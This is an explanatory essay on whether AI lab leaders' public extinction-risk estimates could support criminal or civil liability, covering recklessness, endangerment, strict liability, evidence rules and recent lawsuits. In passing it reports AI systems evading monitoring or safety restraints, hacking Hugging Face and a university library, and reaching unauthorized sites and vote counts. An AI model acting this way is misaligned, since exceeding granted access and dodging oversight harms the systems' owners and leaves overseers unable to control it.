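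Even when many small risks add up to near certainty that someone will be harmed, courts rarely treat this "statistical knowledge", as Simons calls it, as ordinary knowledge. A developer who builds enough skyscrapers can be practically sure that some workers will die, yet prosecutors don't charge developers with knowingly killing them. Simons defends the usual view that acting with statistical knowledge is less culpable than knowing that a single act will kill someone, at least when each risk is acceptable on its own. The concept fits AI's smaller harms better than extinction. A company with hundreds of millions of users can be practically certain that its product will contribute to some of their deaths.

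A legislature can also make it a crime to knowingly put people in danger. The federal law on hazardous waste includes such a crime, called "knowing endangerment", which people commit if they handle waste illegally while knowing that this puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must be substantially certain that they are creating the danger, but not that someone will die. The offence covers only hazardous waste, but if Congress wrote a similar one for AI, a sincere 25 percent estimate would come much closer to proving knowledge.

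### How likely a "substantial" risk has to be

Stuart Russell's comparison with Russian roulette resembles the facts of *Commonwealth v. Malone*, which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided in 1946. James Malone, aged 17, suggested a game of "Russian poker" to a 13-year-old friend, held a revolver against the boy's side and pulled the trigger three times. The gun fired on the third pull and killed the boy. Malone testified that he had put the bullet in a chamber he did not expect to fire, and that he meant no harm. The court upheld his conviction for second-degree murder, reasoning that a grossly reckless act likely to kill shows malice even if the person did not intend to kill.

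*Malone* is weaker support for charging an AI leader than it first appears. The judges relied on a probability of "at least sixty per cent" that the gun would fire, since the game used one bullet, five chambers and three pulls of the trigger. That probability is more than twice the lab head's estimate. The judges also called the shooting "uncalled-for", whereas she would say she was trying to cure diseases.

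The Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Hall* (2000) is much more useful to a prosecutor. Nathan Hall, a former ski racer, was skiing fast and out of control at Vail when he flew off a knoll and killed another skier. A lower court threw out the manslaughter charge because his skiing was not more likely than not to cause a death. The Supreme Court reversed and held that a risk can be substantial even if its probability is "well below fifty percent", because the size of the harm counts too. Its example was a person who points a revolver with one bullet at someone's head and pulls the trigger, though the chance of death is at most one in six.

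The lab head's 25 percent is higher than the revolver's one in six. A 10 percent estimate is lower, but the AI system threatens billions of people rather than one. If the jury thought the evidence supported either figure, it could easily find the risk substantial. But the jury has to decide what risk the conduct actually created, and her opinion is only one piece of evidence. Jurors would probably believe in the danger more readily after a million deaths than they would today.

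Prosecutors won that legal argument, but the jury didn't convict Hall of recklessness. It found him guilty of criminally negligent homicide, and he received 90 days in jail and three years' probation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing*.

English law sets no minimum size of risk for recklessness. In *R v G* (2003), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, quashed the convictions of two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had set fire to newspapers behind a shop. According to the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, the judges held that a person is reckless about a result if they are aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to them, to take that risk. The boys hadn't foreseen that the fire would spread to the building, and the judges thought it unjust to convict them merely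 because someone else would have foreseen it.

Under this test, a lab head who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent would be aware of a risk, as would one who put it at 25 percent. The argument would be about whether taking that risk was reasonable. A sceptic who sincerely saw no risk would not be reckless, but might still be guilty of manslaughter, because English law also punishes killing by gross negligence. *R v G* itself was about damage to property, and the High Court of Australia has described it as making foresight essential to recklessness in that offence.

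### What she has admitted to being aware of

Prosecutors usually have to infer what a defendant was aware of. In Hall's case, they could point to his training in how to ski safely. The Colorado Supreme Court noted that awareness can't be proved directly "absent an admission by the defendant". A public p(doom) looks like that kind of admission, though the judge would have to let the jury hear it.

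Recklessness requires awareness of a risk from one's own conduct, and a leader's public estimate of catastrophe may not show that. "AI may kill everyone", "my company's AI may kill everyone" and "the model we are training now may kill everyone" are different claims, and leaders have mostly made the first. Hubinger put the risk of catastrophe above 10 percent but thought current models carry little risk. If a lab head said the same and the model she was then selling caused a disaster, her lawyers could quote her as evidence that she had thought it safe.

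*Hall* also makes it harder to rely on a general statement, because judges must look at the defendant's specific conduct. The court observed that installing a heater is normally safe, but that wiring a 120-volt heater to a 240-volt circuit can start a deadly fire. "Training AI" is as general as "installing a heater". A prosecutor would have a stronger case with a description such as "releasing a model a week after tests showed that it could disable its own monitoring", and would need to show that the lab head knew about those tests. An internal email about one dangerous model could therefore be stronger evidence than a famous interview about AI in general.

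### Justification and gross deviation

The Colorado judges took their example of a justified risk from the drafters of the Model Penal Code. A surgeon performs an operation that has a 75 percent chance of killing the patient, who will certainly die without it. The surgeon is aware of a very substantial risk but isn't reckless, because the operation is the patient's best chance of survival.

The lab head's work is closer to performing a risky operation without consent on a healthy person who hopes to live longer than to operating on a dying patient. Humanity faces other dangers, but few people think it will almost certainly perish soon without superintelligence. She could reply that rivals will build superintelligence anyway and do it worse, which is the argument about marginal risk.

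Her confidence in that reply wouldn't settle the matter. *Recklessness*, a chapter on the English law, describes a person who takes a risk that she thinks reasonable but that reasonable people think unreasonable. Under the Model Penal Code, a jury would consider the purpose of her conduct and the circumstances known to her, then judge her by the standards of a law-abiding person in her situation. The jury would therefore take into account what she knew about her rivals, but it would decide for itself how much danger that knowledge justified.

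The jury must also find that she departed *grossly* from those standards, which is probably the hardest element for the prosecution. She would point out that every leading lab was doing the same thing, that it was legal, and that the government wanted it done. The White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. None of this would give her immunity, because a person can be reckless while doing something legal, such as skiing, and American judges have long refused to let an industry set its own standard of care. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, the owners of two tugboats lost barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. The owners had to pay even though few other tug companies supplied radios.

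But that was a civil case about money, and a jury deciding whether to send someone to prison may reasonably hesitate to call conduct a gross departure from normal standards when officials praised it and competitors copied it. The prosecution's best answer would be to show that she broke her own company's safety rules or ignored a warning that other labs would have acted on.

Safety work is an even better defence against the most serious charges. New York treats a reckless killing as murder if the killer showed "depraved indifference to human life". The New York Appellate Digest's *Grossly Negligent and Reckless Driving Did Not Support Conviction for Depraved Indifference* (2014) describes a driver who killed a pedestrian during a police chase. The state's highest court held that his driving was reckless but did not show depraved indifference, because he had tried to avoid hitting people.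 A lab head with a serious safety team could likewise answer a murder charge by arguing that she had tried to prevent deaths, though a jury might still convict her of manslaughter.

### Endangering people without hurting them

If no disaster has happened, prosecutors need an offence that doesn't require one. The Model Penal Code includes such an offence, and many states have their own version, usually a misdemeanour. The wording varies between states in ways that would matter to an AI company.

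| Where | What a person must recklessly do | Must the danger be imminent? |
|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code; Pennsylvania | Place another person in danger of death or serious injury, or do something that may | No |
| New York; Colorado | Create a substantial risk of serious injury to another person | No |
| Washington | Create a substantial risk of death or serious injury to another person | No |
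| Texas | Place another person in imminent danger of serious injury | Yes |
| Arizona | Endanger another person with a substantial risk of imminent death or injury | Yes |
| California | No general offence | n/a |

California's lack of a general endangerment offence matters most, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have their headquarters there. The state punishes particular kinds of endangerment, such as reckless driving and exposing a child to danger, but none of those offences covers training a model. After a deadly disaster, a California prosecutor could charge a lab head with murder, on the theory that they consciously disregarded a danger to life. But the state's Supreme Court held in *People v. Reyes* (2023) that the act must carry a high degree of probability of death, and it is doubtful whether a 25 percent chance is enough.

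SpaceX is based in Texas, where the law requires the danger to be imminent. A catastrophe that might happen sometime in the next ten years isn't imminent in any ordinary sense. Christiano's estimates for a single year come closer, but a year is still much longer than the moment before a crash.

Even where the danger need not be imminent, prosecutors must identify who was in danger. In the Colorado Supreme Court case *People v. Griego* (2018), police had twice caught a man driving drunk. Once, he swerved across the road, and the nearest oncoming driver pulled over at least 100 feet away. The other time, an officer found him asleep at an intersection with the car in drive and nobody else nearby. Prosecutors charged him with attempted reckless manslaughter and attempted assault, naming as victims "any and all members of the public in his vicinity". They used his seven earlier arrests as evidence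 that he knew the risk.

A jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court held that the prosecution had to show a risk to an "actual, discernible person". Danger to the public at large was not enough, because otherwise prosecutors could turn every case of drunk driving into a serious felony. So even with good evidence that someone was aware of a danger, prosecutors must also show that it threatened a particular person.

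A prosecutor could try to distinguish the lab head's case from *Griego*. Griego's roads were nearly empty, so perhaps nobody was in danger, whereas a real 25 percent chance of human extinction endangers everyone, so the victims are easy to name. That argument is logically sound, but the judges in *Griego* were worried about an offence with no clear limit, and a crime of endangering humanity through research would worry them at least as much. *Griego* also concerned Colorado's law of attempt, so courts elsewhere could read their own endangerment offences more broadly.

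English law, which applies where Google DeepMind is based, may fit the accusation better. A 2022 statute makes it an offence to create a risk of serious harm to the public, intentionally or recklessly, without a reasonable excuse. The maximum sentence is ten years. Parliament passed it mainly with disruptive protesters in mind, but its wording doesn't require imminence or an identifiable victim. Under this statute and the test in *R v G*, a worried executive would mostly have to argue that the work didn't really create the risk or that there was a reasonable excuse for it.

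### Intent, recklessness and punishment in civil cases

People who survive an AI disaster could also sue for compensation. American judges often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law of civil wrongs. Under the *Restatement*, someone intends a consequence if they act in order to produce it or know that it is "substantially certain" to result. The lab head's estimate fails this test for the same reason it fails the criminal test for knowledge. The commentary also advises courts to apply "substantially certain" only when the harm threatens a particular person or a small group in one place, which excludes most statistical knowledge.

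The *Restatement*'s test for recklessness is more favourable to the victims. It has two parts:

- The person knows of the risk, or knows facts that would make it obvious to someone else in the same situation.
- The cost of a precaution is so slight, compared with the risk, that failing to take it shows indifference.

Her p(doom) is good evidence for the first part, at least if she tied it to her own work. For the second, suppose that delaying a model by two months would have cost her company $1 billion and lowered the chance of the million deaths by a tenth of a percentage point. If a court values a life at $10 million, roughly the figure that US agencies use, the delay was worth

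1,000,000 × $10 million × 0.001 = $10 billion,

or ten times what it cost. If the danger was the death of all eight billion people, the same delay was worth $80 trillion, and a billion dollars looks very slight indeed.

The tenth of a percentage point is the hardest number in this calculation to support. The victims' lawyers have to name a precaution and show that it would have reduced the risk, but they can't work out from a leader's total estimate how much any particular delay or test would have helped.

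To win punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant, victims in California must also prove "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil disputes. Malice includes "despicable conduct" carried on with a "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), the state's Supreme Court allowed such a claim against a drunk driver, and required the plaintiff to show that the defendant was aware of the "probable dangerous consequences" of his conduct. The court allowed the claim even though a drunk driver is unlikely to hit anyone on a given trip, which counts against a lab head's likely argument that a 10 or 25 percent chance of catastrophe isn't "probable".

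Under the same statute, a company pays punitive damages for an employee's malice only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault, for instance by authorizing the conduct or by knowingly keeping on a dangerous employee. This makes a chief executive's statements especially useful to a plaintiff. Hubinger's estimate is more specific than most chief executives' statements, but a plaintiff seeking punitive damages from Anthropic would probably prefer to use Amodei's.

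### Liability without fault

A plaintiff may not need to prove anything about the lab head's state of mind. Strict liability, which Fletcher discussed for falling aircraft, also applies to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil puts frontier AI in the same category.

The *Restatement* treats an activity as abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that courts could apply this doctrine to training and deploying systems with "unpredictable and uncontrollable properties" if judges are persuaded of the danger. State legislatures could also instruct courts to do so.

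Under this rule, the victims could still use the lab head's p(doom), but as expert opinion on how dangerous the activity is. If she has said the risk is 25 percent even though her company is careful, she has conceded most of the first condition. To undo that concession, she would have to persuade the court that her estimate was worthless.

The company would have a stronger argument on the second condition. The *Restatement*'s commentary says that an activity can be in common usage even if only one company carries it on, and gives the example of electric wires, which reach most buildings. A company whose chatbot is on most people's phones could compare itself to the electricity supplier. The plaintiff would reply that the dangerous activity is building frontier models, which only a few companies do, and that using a chatbot is as different from training one as using electricity is from running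 a nuclear reactor.

Two further limits would reduce what victims could recover. The condition of "reasonable care" by everyone involved rules out deliberate misuse, so the doctrine fits a system that escapes control better than one that terrorists use to design a virus. The doctrine also doesn't protect people who came into contact with the activity to benefit from it. A court might therefore reject claims from an AI company's customers but allow them from people who had never used its products.

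Ordinary damages also do little to discourage a disaster so large that the company could never pay for it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would use punitive damages to deal with this. When a company's system causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse, the court would make the company pay for the larger risk it ran. Suppose a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage that nobody could pay for, an expected loss of $10 billion. If it also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the danger, the court should add

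$10 billion ÷ 0.1 = $100 billion

to the bill for the smaller accident. The company then expects to pay 0.1 × $100 billion = $10 billion, the full cost of the risk.

Weil's proposal would require large changes in the law. California's rule requires malice, and Weil wants the payments to apply without it. The U.S. Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages will rarely be constitutional if they are ten or more times the ordinary damages. If the smaller accident did $1 billion of damage, the plaintiff could probably get no more than about $9 billion in punitive damages, less than a tenth of what the formula requires. The formula also becomes unworkable at the probabilities that AI leaders give. A 25 percent chance of killing everyone comes to an expected loss of $20,000 trillion, so one modest accident would bankrupt any company in the world.

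Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung expect lawsuits to play a smaller part, as a "gap-filler" until regulation is in place. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees, arguing that liability directly addresses the central problem that companies create risks for other people. Weil has the better argument about incentives, but lawsuits after the event are least able to create those incentives when the event is extinction.

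### Where the charge is weakest

All these tests apply only if the lab head did something that endangered people. Releasing a model to the public may well qualify. It is less clear that training one on guarded computers does, or writing a paper about how to train one, because someone at the company would still have to decide to connect the system to the outside world. Anthropic's disclosure that models reached real outside systems during testing weakens this defence, since a lab can then affect outsiders before it decides to release anything. But the disclosure falls well short of showing that ordinary research puts anyone in danger of death.

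Causation becomes harder to prove as more people become involved. If the company's own system kills a million people, the company has caused the deaths, even if a rival's system would have killed them a year later. If criminals steal the model and use it, or a rival builds the lethal system with methods the company published, the lab head's lawyers can argue that somebody else's choice was the real cause. Under a Model Penal Code rule similar to the one in the frightened mink case, the harm must also be of roughly the kind that the defendant was aware of risking, and must not be too remote or accidental to have a fair bearing on guilt.

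Civil courts have sometimes let plaintiffs recover damages without identifying which of several possible defendants harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman sued over a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, which was later linked to cancer in daughters. Several companies had made the drug, and she couldn't tell which had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court let her recover from the makers in proportion to their market shares. If swarms of AI agents from several labs caused a disaster and nobody could tell them apart, survivors might try the same approach. It would not help a prosecutor, who has to show that the particular defendant caused the deaths.

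Manslaughter charges and compensation are possible after a disaster that kills a million people, but extinction would leave nobody to prosecute or sue. The law could therefore address extinction only beforehand, and Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt a suit to prevent it would succeed.

Compulsory insurance would apply before any harm occurred, without anyone having to sue. In a February 2026 talk at Harvard, Weil proposed requiring companies to carry more liability insurance as their models gain potentially dangerous capabilities. Insurers would charge more for a riskier model before its developer could deploy it, whatever the chief executive believed. But Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, requiring full cover would stop the company from deploying its most dangerous models,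 while requiring less would leave the public carrying the rest of the risk.

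## How have courts treated these statements so far?

A lawyer can use a leader's p(doom) against a company only if a judge admits it as evidence, and only for a purpose relevant to the case. Lawyers have tried to bring fears of extinction into at least four American cases. In Musk's suit against Altman, the judge stopped an expert from talking about extinction. In San Francisco, a jury convicted a protester who had sat in front of the chained doors of OpenAI's headquarters. Florida and a group of four nonprofits brought the other two cases, which are at an early stage, so the plaintiffs' allegations are still unproven.

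### How a remark becomes evidence

Suppose the driver on the damaged bridge works for a taxi firm, and the bridge gives way and kills a passenger. The family sues, and a surviving passenger offers to testify that the driver put the chance of death at one in ten. Courts usually bar hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. But the Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states follow in outline, let each side offer the other side's own words, known as an opposing-party statement. The driver can explain the remark in court.

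A statement can qualify even if it is a boast or a sales pitch rather than a confession. A plaintiff who wants to use Amodei's 25 percent estimate against Anthropic therefore doesn't have to refute the theory that such warnings are marketing. The company can still offer that theory to the jury as a reason to give the statement little weight.

This exemption works only against the party that made the statement. The driver's remark is evidence against the driver, but not against the county that failed to repair the bridge. Likewise, a plaintiff suing Meta can't use the exemption to offer Amodei's estimate as proof that AI is dangerous.

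The hearsay rule doesn't apply if a lawyer offers a statement for some purpose other than proving it true. The family might argue that the driver's remark shows the driver was worried, whatever the real chance was. Lawyers can likewise use a leader's warning to prove what the leader believed or to explain why the leader did something. If they use it to prove that AI is dangerous, they are relying on the warning being true.

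Under the federal rules of evidence, a company's own statements include those made by people it authorized to speak on the subject, and those made by any employee about a matter within the scope of the job while still employed. Amodei's answer on stage easily qualifies. Hubinger's post probably does too, even though he wrote "I personally", because he leads alignment science at Anthropic and was writing about alignment. Florida has a similar rule. California's is narrower and requires that the speaker had authority to speak for the company. Courts readily infer that authority for top executives but not for everyone below them, so a California judge might treat Hubinger's figure as his alone. Coxon's post might not qualify even under the federal rule, because he wrote it as he was leaving.

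Altman made his two best-known remarks about the end of humanity in February and June 2015, before OpenAI was founded that December. A plaintiff can offer the remarks against Altman personally, but he wasn't speaking as an OpenAI employee.

Courts are stricter about opinions. An expert may give one only if the judge finds that it rests on enough facts and a reliable method. Under *Daubert*, a 1993 U.S. Supreme Court decision, judges consider factors such as whether the method can be tested, its error rate and whether other specialists accept it. A p(doom) estimate does badly by these criteria, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor gave.

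A party's own statement doesn't have to pass that test. The committee that wrote the federal rules deliberately exempted such statements from the limits on opinion and the requirement of first-hand knowledge. As a result, a chief executive's guess can reach a jury more easily than a professor's considered estimate. The rule allows this seemingly backwards result because it is meant to be fair between opponents, not to select the most accurate evidence.

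A judge may exclude even relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Prejudice is unfair when it could lead jurors to decide on an improper basis, such as fear. If the family were suing the taxi firm over an inflated fare, a judge would probably exclude the driver's one-in-ten remark, however clear it was.

### Musk v. Altman

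Elon Musk's case was mainly about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a business. He co-founded the organization, and in a trial that opened in federal court in Oakland in late April 2026, he accused his former partners of looting the charity. His lawyers wanted to call Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who compared AI development to Russian roulette, as an expert witness.

Local News Matters describes a four-hour pretrial hearing at which OpenAI tried to keep Russell from testifying. Its lawyers didn't dispute his credentials, but argued that his opinions were personal views without adequate scientific support. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said she would probably let him testify. OpenAI's lawyer then asked her to at least exclude his view that artificial general intelligence might be an existential risk, which Russell had put at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years. The lawyer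 argued that the estimate had no scientific basis and would prejudice jurors, who might start to worry about themselves and their families.

If the risk is the same every year, the chance of at least one such event in ten years is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6 percent at the low end, and

1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26.3 percent at the high end.

So Russell's range comes to about 10 to 26 percent over the decade, very close to Amodei's 10 to 25 percent. The match is partly a coincidence, because Amodei was talking about civilizational catastrophes in general and gave no period. Still, OpenAI's lawyer was attacking as baseless a figure much like one that the head of a rival lab had given in public. The similarity doesn't make the figure right, since the same arguments have probably persuaded both men. But it shows how much presentation could matter to a jury, since 26 percent in a decade might alarm a juror far more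 than 3 percent a year, although the two are the same estimate.

Musk's lawyers didn't estimate the risk themselves. They cited industry leaders' estimates only to support the view that a risk existed. Estimates of 1, 10 and 25 percent conflict, but all can support the claim that the risk isn't negligible. This use still depended on the estimates being roughly true, so the hearsay rule applied. Altman was a defendant, so Musk's side could offer his signature on the 2023 extinction statement against him. Amodei and Hassabis weren't parties to the case. Russell could have relied on their estimates in forming his opinion if other experts in his field would, but experts usually can't repeat such material to a jury just to bolster their own opinions.

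Gonzalez Rogers deferred a decision on extinction testimony at that hearing and ruled on 30 April, before the jury came in. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that she barred Russell from discussing "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios. "He can testify to the risks I've found credible," she said. When Musk's lawyer, Steve Molo, insisted that the extinction risks were real, she replied, "I believe you may believe that." Molo answered that many experts worldwide agreed, and that everyone could die because of AI. She called it ironic that Musk, despite these risks, was "eviscerating a company that's in the exact space", and said she suspected that plenty of people didn't want to put humanity's future in his hands.

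The judge's main reason, as NTD reports it, was relevance. Musk's claims concerned a charitable trust, and she told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She accepted that AI had risks but wouldn't let them sidetrack the trial. Her remark about credible risks suggests that she may also have doubted the support for the extinction scenarios. A judge in a case about AI's dangers could admit the same testimony without contradicting her, and one trial judge's ruling on evidence doesn't bind another.

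Molo reasonably argued that the danger was relevant. He suggested that because OpenAI presents itself as a company trying to prevent such risks, jurors might want to know how serious they are before deciding whether it had betrayed its purpose. But to decide that, jurors needed to know what the founders feared and promised, not whether the fear was correct. They could hear about extinction as a founder's motive, but they could not hear an expert testify that it was a real possibility. Musk had testified earlier in the trial that he had worried AI "could also kill everyone" when he explained why he wanted a charity to develop it.

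Musk's claims were about the charity, so no verdict on them could have decided whether AI threatens humanity. Gonzalez Rogers said the trial was not about whether AI had damaged humanity, though a federal court might one day hold a trial on that question.

### The protester and the subpoena

Wynd Kaufmyn's trial in San Francisco could have come closer to the question. On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of an OpenAI office and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*, police told them they could continue protesting on the public sidewalk a few feet away. Kaufmyn was among those who refused to move, and a jury later convicted her.

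In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office walked onstage during a public conversation with Altman at a San Francisco theatre and served him with a subpoena to appear as a defence witness. A judge quashed it, so Altman didn't have to testify.

The obvious defence for someone in Kaufmyn's position is necessity, which excuses a minor crime that prevents a greater harm. Under California's standard jury instruction, defendants must prove all of the following:

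- They acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm to themselves or someone else.
- They had no adequate legal alternative.
- Their act didn't create a greater danger than the one they avoided.
- They believed that the act was necessary, and a reasonable person would have believed it too.
- They hadn't substantially contributed to the emergency.

AI leaders' warnings bear on whether a protester's belief in the danger was reasonable. She could tell a jury that she thought OpenAI might help to kill everyone because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned about extinction. The hearsay rule wouldn't bar this testimony, because she would be offering his words to explain their effect on her. Altman wouldn't need to testify, because the warnings are public.

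But his warnings would do little to establish the other elements of the defence. A catastrophe at some unknown date isn't an emergency in the usual sense, and nobody could expect to prevent it by padlocking one door. Protesters also have legal alternatives, such as campaigning, voting and suing. In *People v. Garziano* (1991), a California appeal court held that people who trespassed at a clinic to stop abortions, which were legal, couldn't plead necessity. Developing AI is also legal. Even if Altman had testified that he thought AI had a 25 percent chance of killing everyone, a judge applying these rules could have kept the defence from the jury.

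The jury convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. So any necessity defence failed, either because the judge didn't allow it or because the jurors rejected it. The San Francisco District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, didn't mention one when she announced the verdict. She said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety as a means to an end. That is a prosecutor's interpretation, and the four convictions are compatible with any view about AI. The court set Kaufmyn's sentencing for 22 June 2026.

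### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued OpenAI and Altman in state court on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten claims, including deceptive and unfair trade practices, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct".

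The state's lawyers cite the risk of extinction to argue that the defendants knew ChatGPT was dangerous, mostly in a section of the complaint headed "OpenAI and Altman Know ChatGPT's Dangers But Ignore Them".

| Paragraph | Words that Florida relies on | What Florida infers from them |
|---|---|---|
| 135 | Altman's 2015 blog post, in which a superhuman machine "wipes us out" while pursuing some other goal | Altman promised recruits a utopia although he recognized that the project could cause extinction |
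| 157 | His joke about the end of the world, his 2023 remarks about AI that designs pathogens or hacks computers, and his survival supplies | The threat of ChatGPT "is not lost on" OpenAI or Altman |
| 158 | A 2019 announcement that calls artificial general intelligence the most important technology in human history | Altman plans for his own safety but not for that of people in Florida |
| 268 | No quotation, only the phrase "according to them" | The defendants released ChatGPT despite its potential to cause extinction, and its dangers outweigh its benefits |

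The harms that Florida says have already happened are of other kinds. Paragraph 5 lists mass shooters whom ChatGPT helped, vulnerable people whom it encouraged to kill themselves, professionals who were publicly humiliated, users who lost critical thinking skills and minors who became addicted. Altman wrote his blog post about a hypothetical superhuman machine more than seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Someone can foresee that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity without foreseeing that a chatbot might encourage a teenager to self-harm, as with the blasting company and the mink.

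Another weakness of paragraph 135 is its suggestion that Altman was hiding something from the scientists he recruited. He had published the warning on his own blog, where any of them could read it.

Florida offers much better evidence of awareness elsewhere in the same document. It quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which the company acknowledged that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". Florida also alleges that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, cut months of safety testing to one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. Unlike remarks about the end of the world, these allegations, if proven, would show what the defendants knew about a particular product and the harms it might cause.

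Florida may not have to prove knowledge. Under its trade practices law, a violation is "willful", and can bring a penalty of up to $10,000, if the defendant knew *or should have known* that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida pleads both knowledge and negligence, so a jury could find against Altman even if it thought his joke was only a joke. News coverage blurred the difference between the two. The headline of Waagmeester (2026), *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*, uses "knew", while the article's first sentence uses "should've known".

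Florida's lawyers can still use the remarks to make Altman look bad. They call his attitude "cavalier" and say that the companies' "insatiable quest" to win the AI race drove the harms. The second half of his joke, about great companies, is more useful to them than the first because it can suggest that he cared more about profit than about survival. A judge might let jurors hear it as evidence of motive, but the objection about unfair prejudice is also strongest here. A juror who is angry that a rich man joked about everyone's death may think less carefully about whether ChatGPT caused a particular shooting.

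Paragraph 268 goes further than the others by counting extinction among the dangers that outweigh ChatGPT's benefits. Florida is therefore using the leaders' belief as evidence of how dangerous the product is. The extinction claim relies heavily on the words "according to them". The lawyers seem to recognize this, because the next paragraph begins "More immediately" and returns to self-harm, violence and addiction.

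In September a federal judge sent the case from federal court back to the Florida courts, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). The judge ruled on where the state's claims belong and made no finding about what Altman knew.

On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026) reports his claim that OpenAI has admitted it can't regulate its own technology. According to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026), the motion cites incidents in which OpenAI's models got round safety restraints, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face and unauthorized access to an Australian health department's site. It also cites reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands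 of incidents of problematic behaviour. Most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

The motion makes one of the remarks in paragraph 157 more useful than it was in June. An interviewer asked Altman in 2023 why people should be nervous about AI, and one of his examples was an AI that could hack into computer systems. OpenAI's models have now done that. Because this warning matches the harm, it is far better evidence that he foresaw what happened than anything he has said about extinction.

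In a video, Uthmeier also invited Altman to join the state's request if he had meant his recent statements supporting slower development. An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". The reply is consistent with what Altman has said, since someone can sincerely favour a joint slowdown and still oppose an order that binds only their own company.

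### Four nonprofits against five developers

On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

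Florida accuses OpenAI of lying about safety, while the nonprofits mostly treat the companies' statements as true. Their complaint recounts the leaders' warnings of disaster and continues, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," adding that science and independent experts support the warnings. So the nonprofits are offering the warnings as evidence both that the danger is real and that the companies know about it.

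The nonprofits' complaint overstates the warnings. It claims that the defendants assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of every human being. But when it discusses each company, the only percentage it cites is Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". For Google, it cites a DeepMind paper about harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", but no estimate of how likely they are. For Meta, it quotes Mark Zuckerberg saying that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns", such as misuse in cyberattacks and keeping humanity in control, which someone could say about a technology they considered fairly safe.

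The rules on attribution would also limit which statements could be used against which defendants. Anthropic's registration statement is plainly Anthropic's own words, and Google would find it hard to disown a paper that its AI laboratory published. When Musk spoke of "summoning the demon" in 2014, he ran SpaceX, but it didn't build AI. Altman is a defendant in Florida but not here, and he made his 2015 remarks before the company the nonprofits are suing existed. Even good evidence against Anthropic isn't automatically evidence against Meta, so the company that has said least about extinction is in the best position to object.

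The nonprofits also allege that the defendants already know their systems don't consistently act as intended and that no reliable method exists to control them. Lawyers can test these claims about present facts against internal documents and incident reports, without anyone having to forecast a catastrophe. The complaint lists some of the incidents, including an attempt by AI agents to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a case in which an agent got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

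The nonprofits' legal theory barely depends on anyone's state of mind. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's Supreme Court has described liability under it as strict. ABC News reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. These accusations resemble California's definition of a nuisance, which covers things that injure health or obstruct the free use of property. A factory can be a nuisance even if its owner believes the smoke is harmless. Proving that Amodei is right would therefore help the nonprofits a great deal more than proving what he believes.

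Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. This is a sensible argument, because the California Supreme Court held in 2023, in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna, that an organization can sue on this basis if it spent the resources responding to the practice it complains about, and not merely preparing for the lawsuit. The law requires the loss to be real but not large, so it doesn't matter that this one is tiny compared with human extinction.

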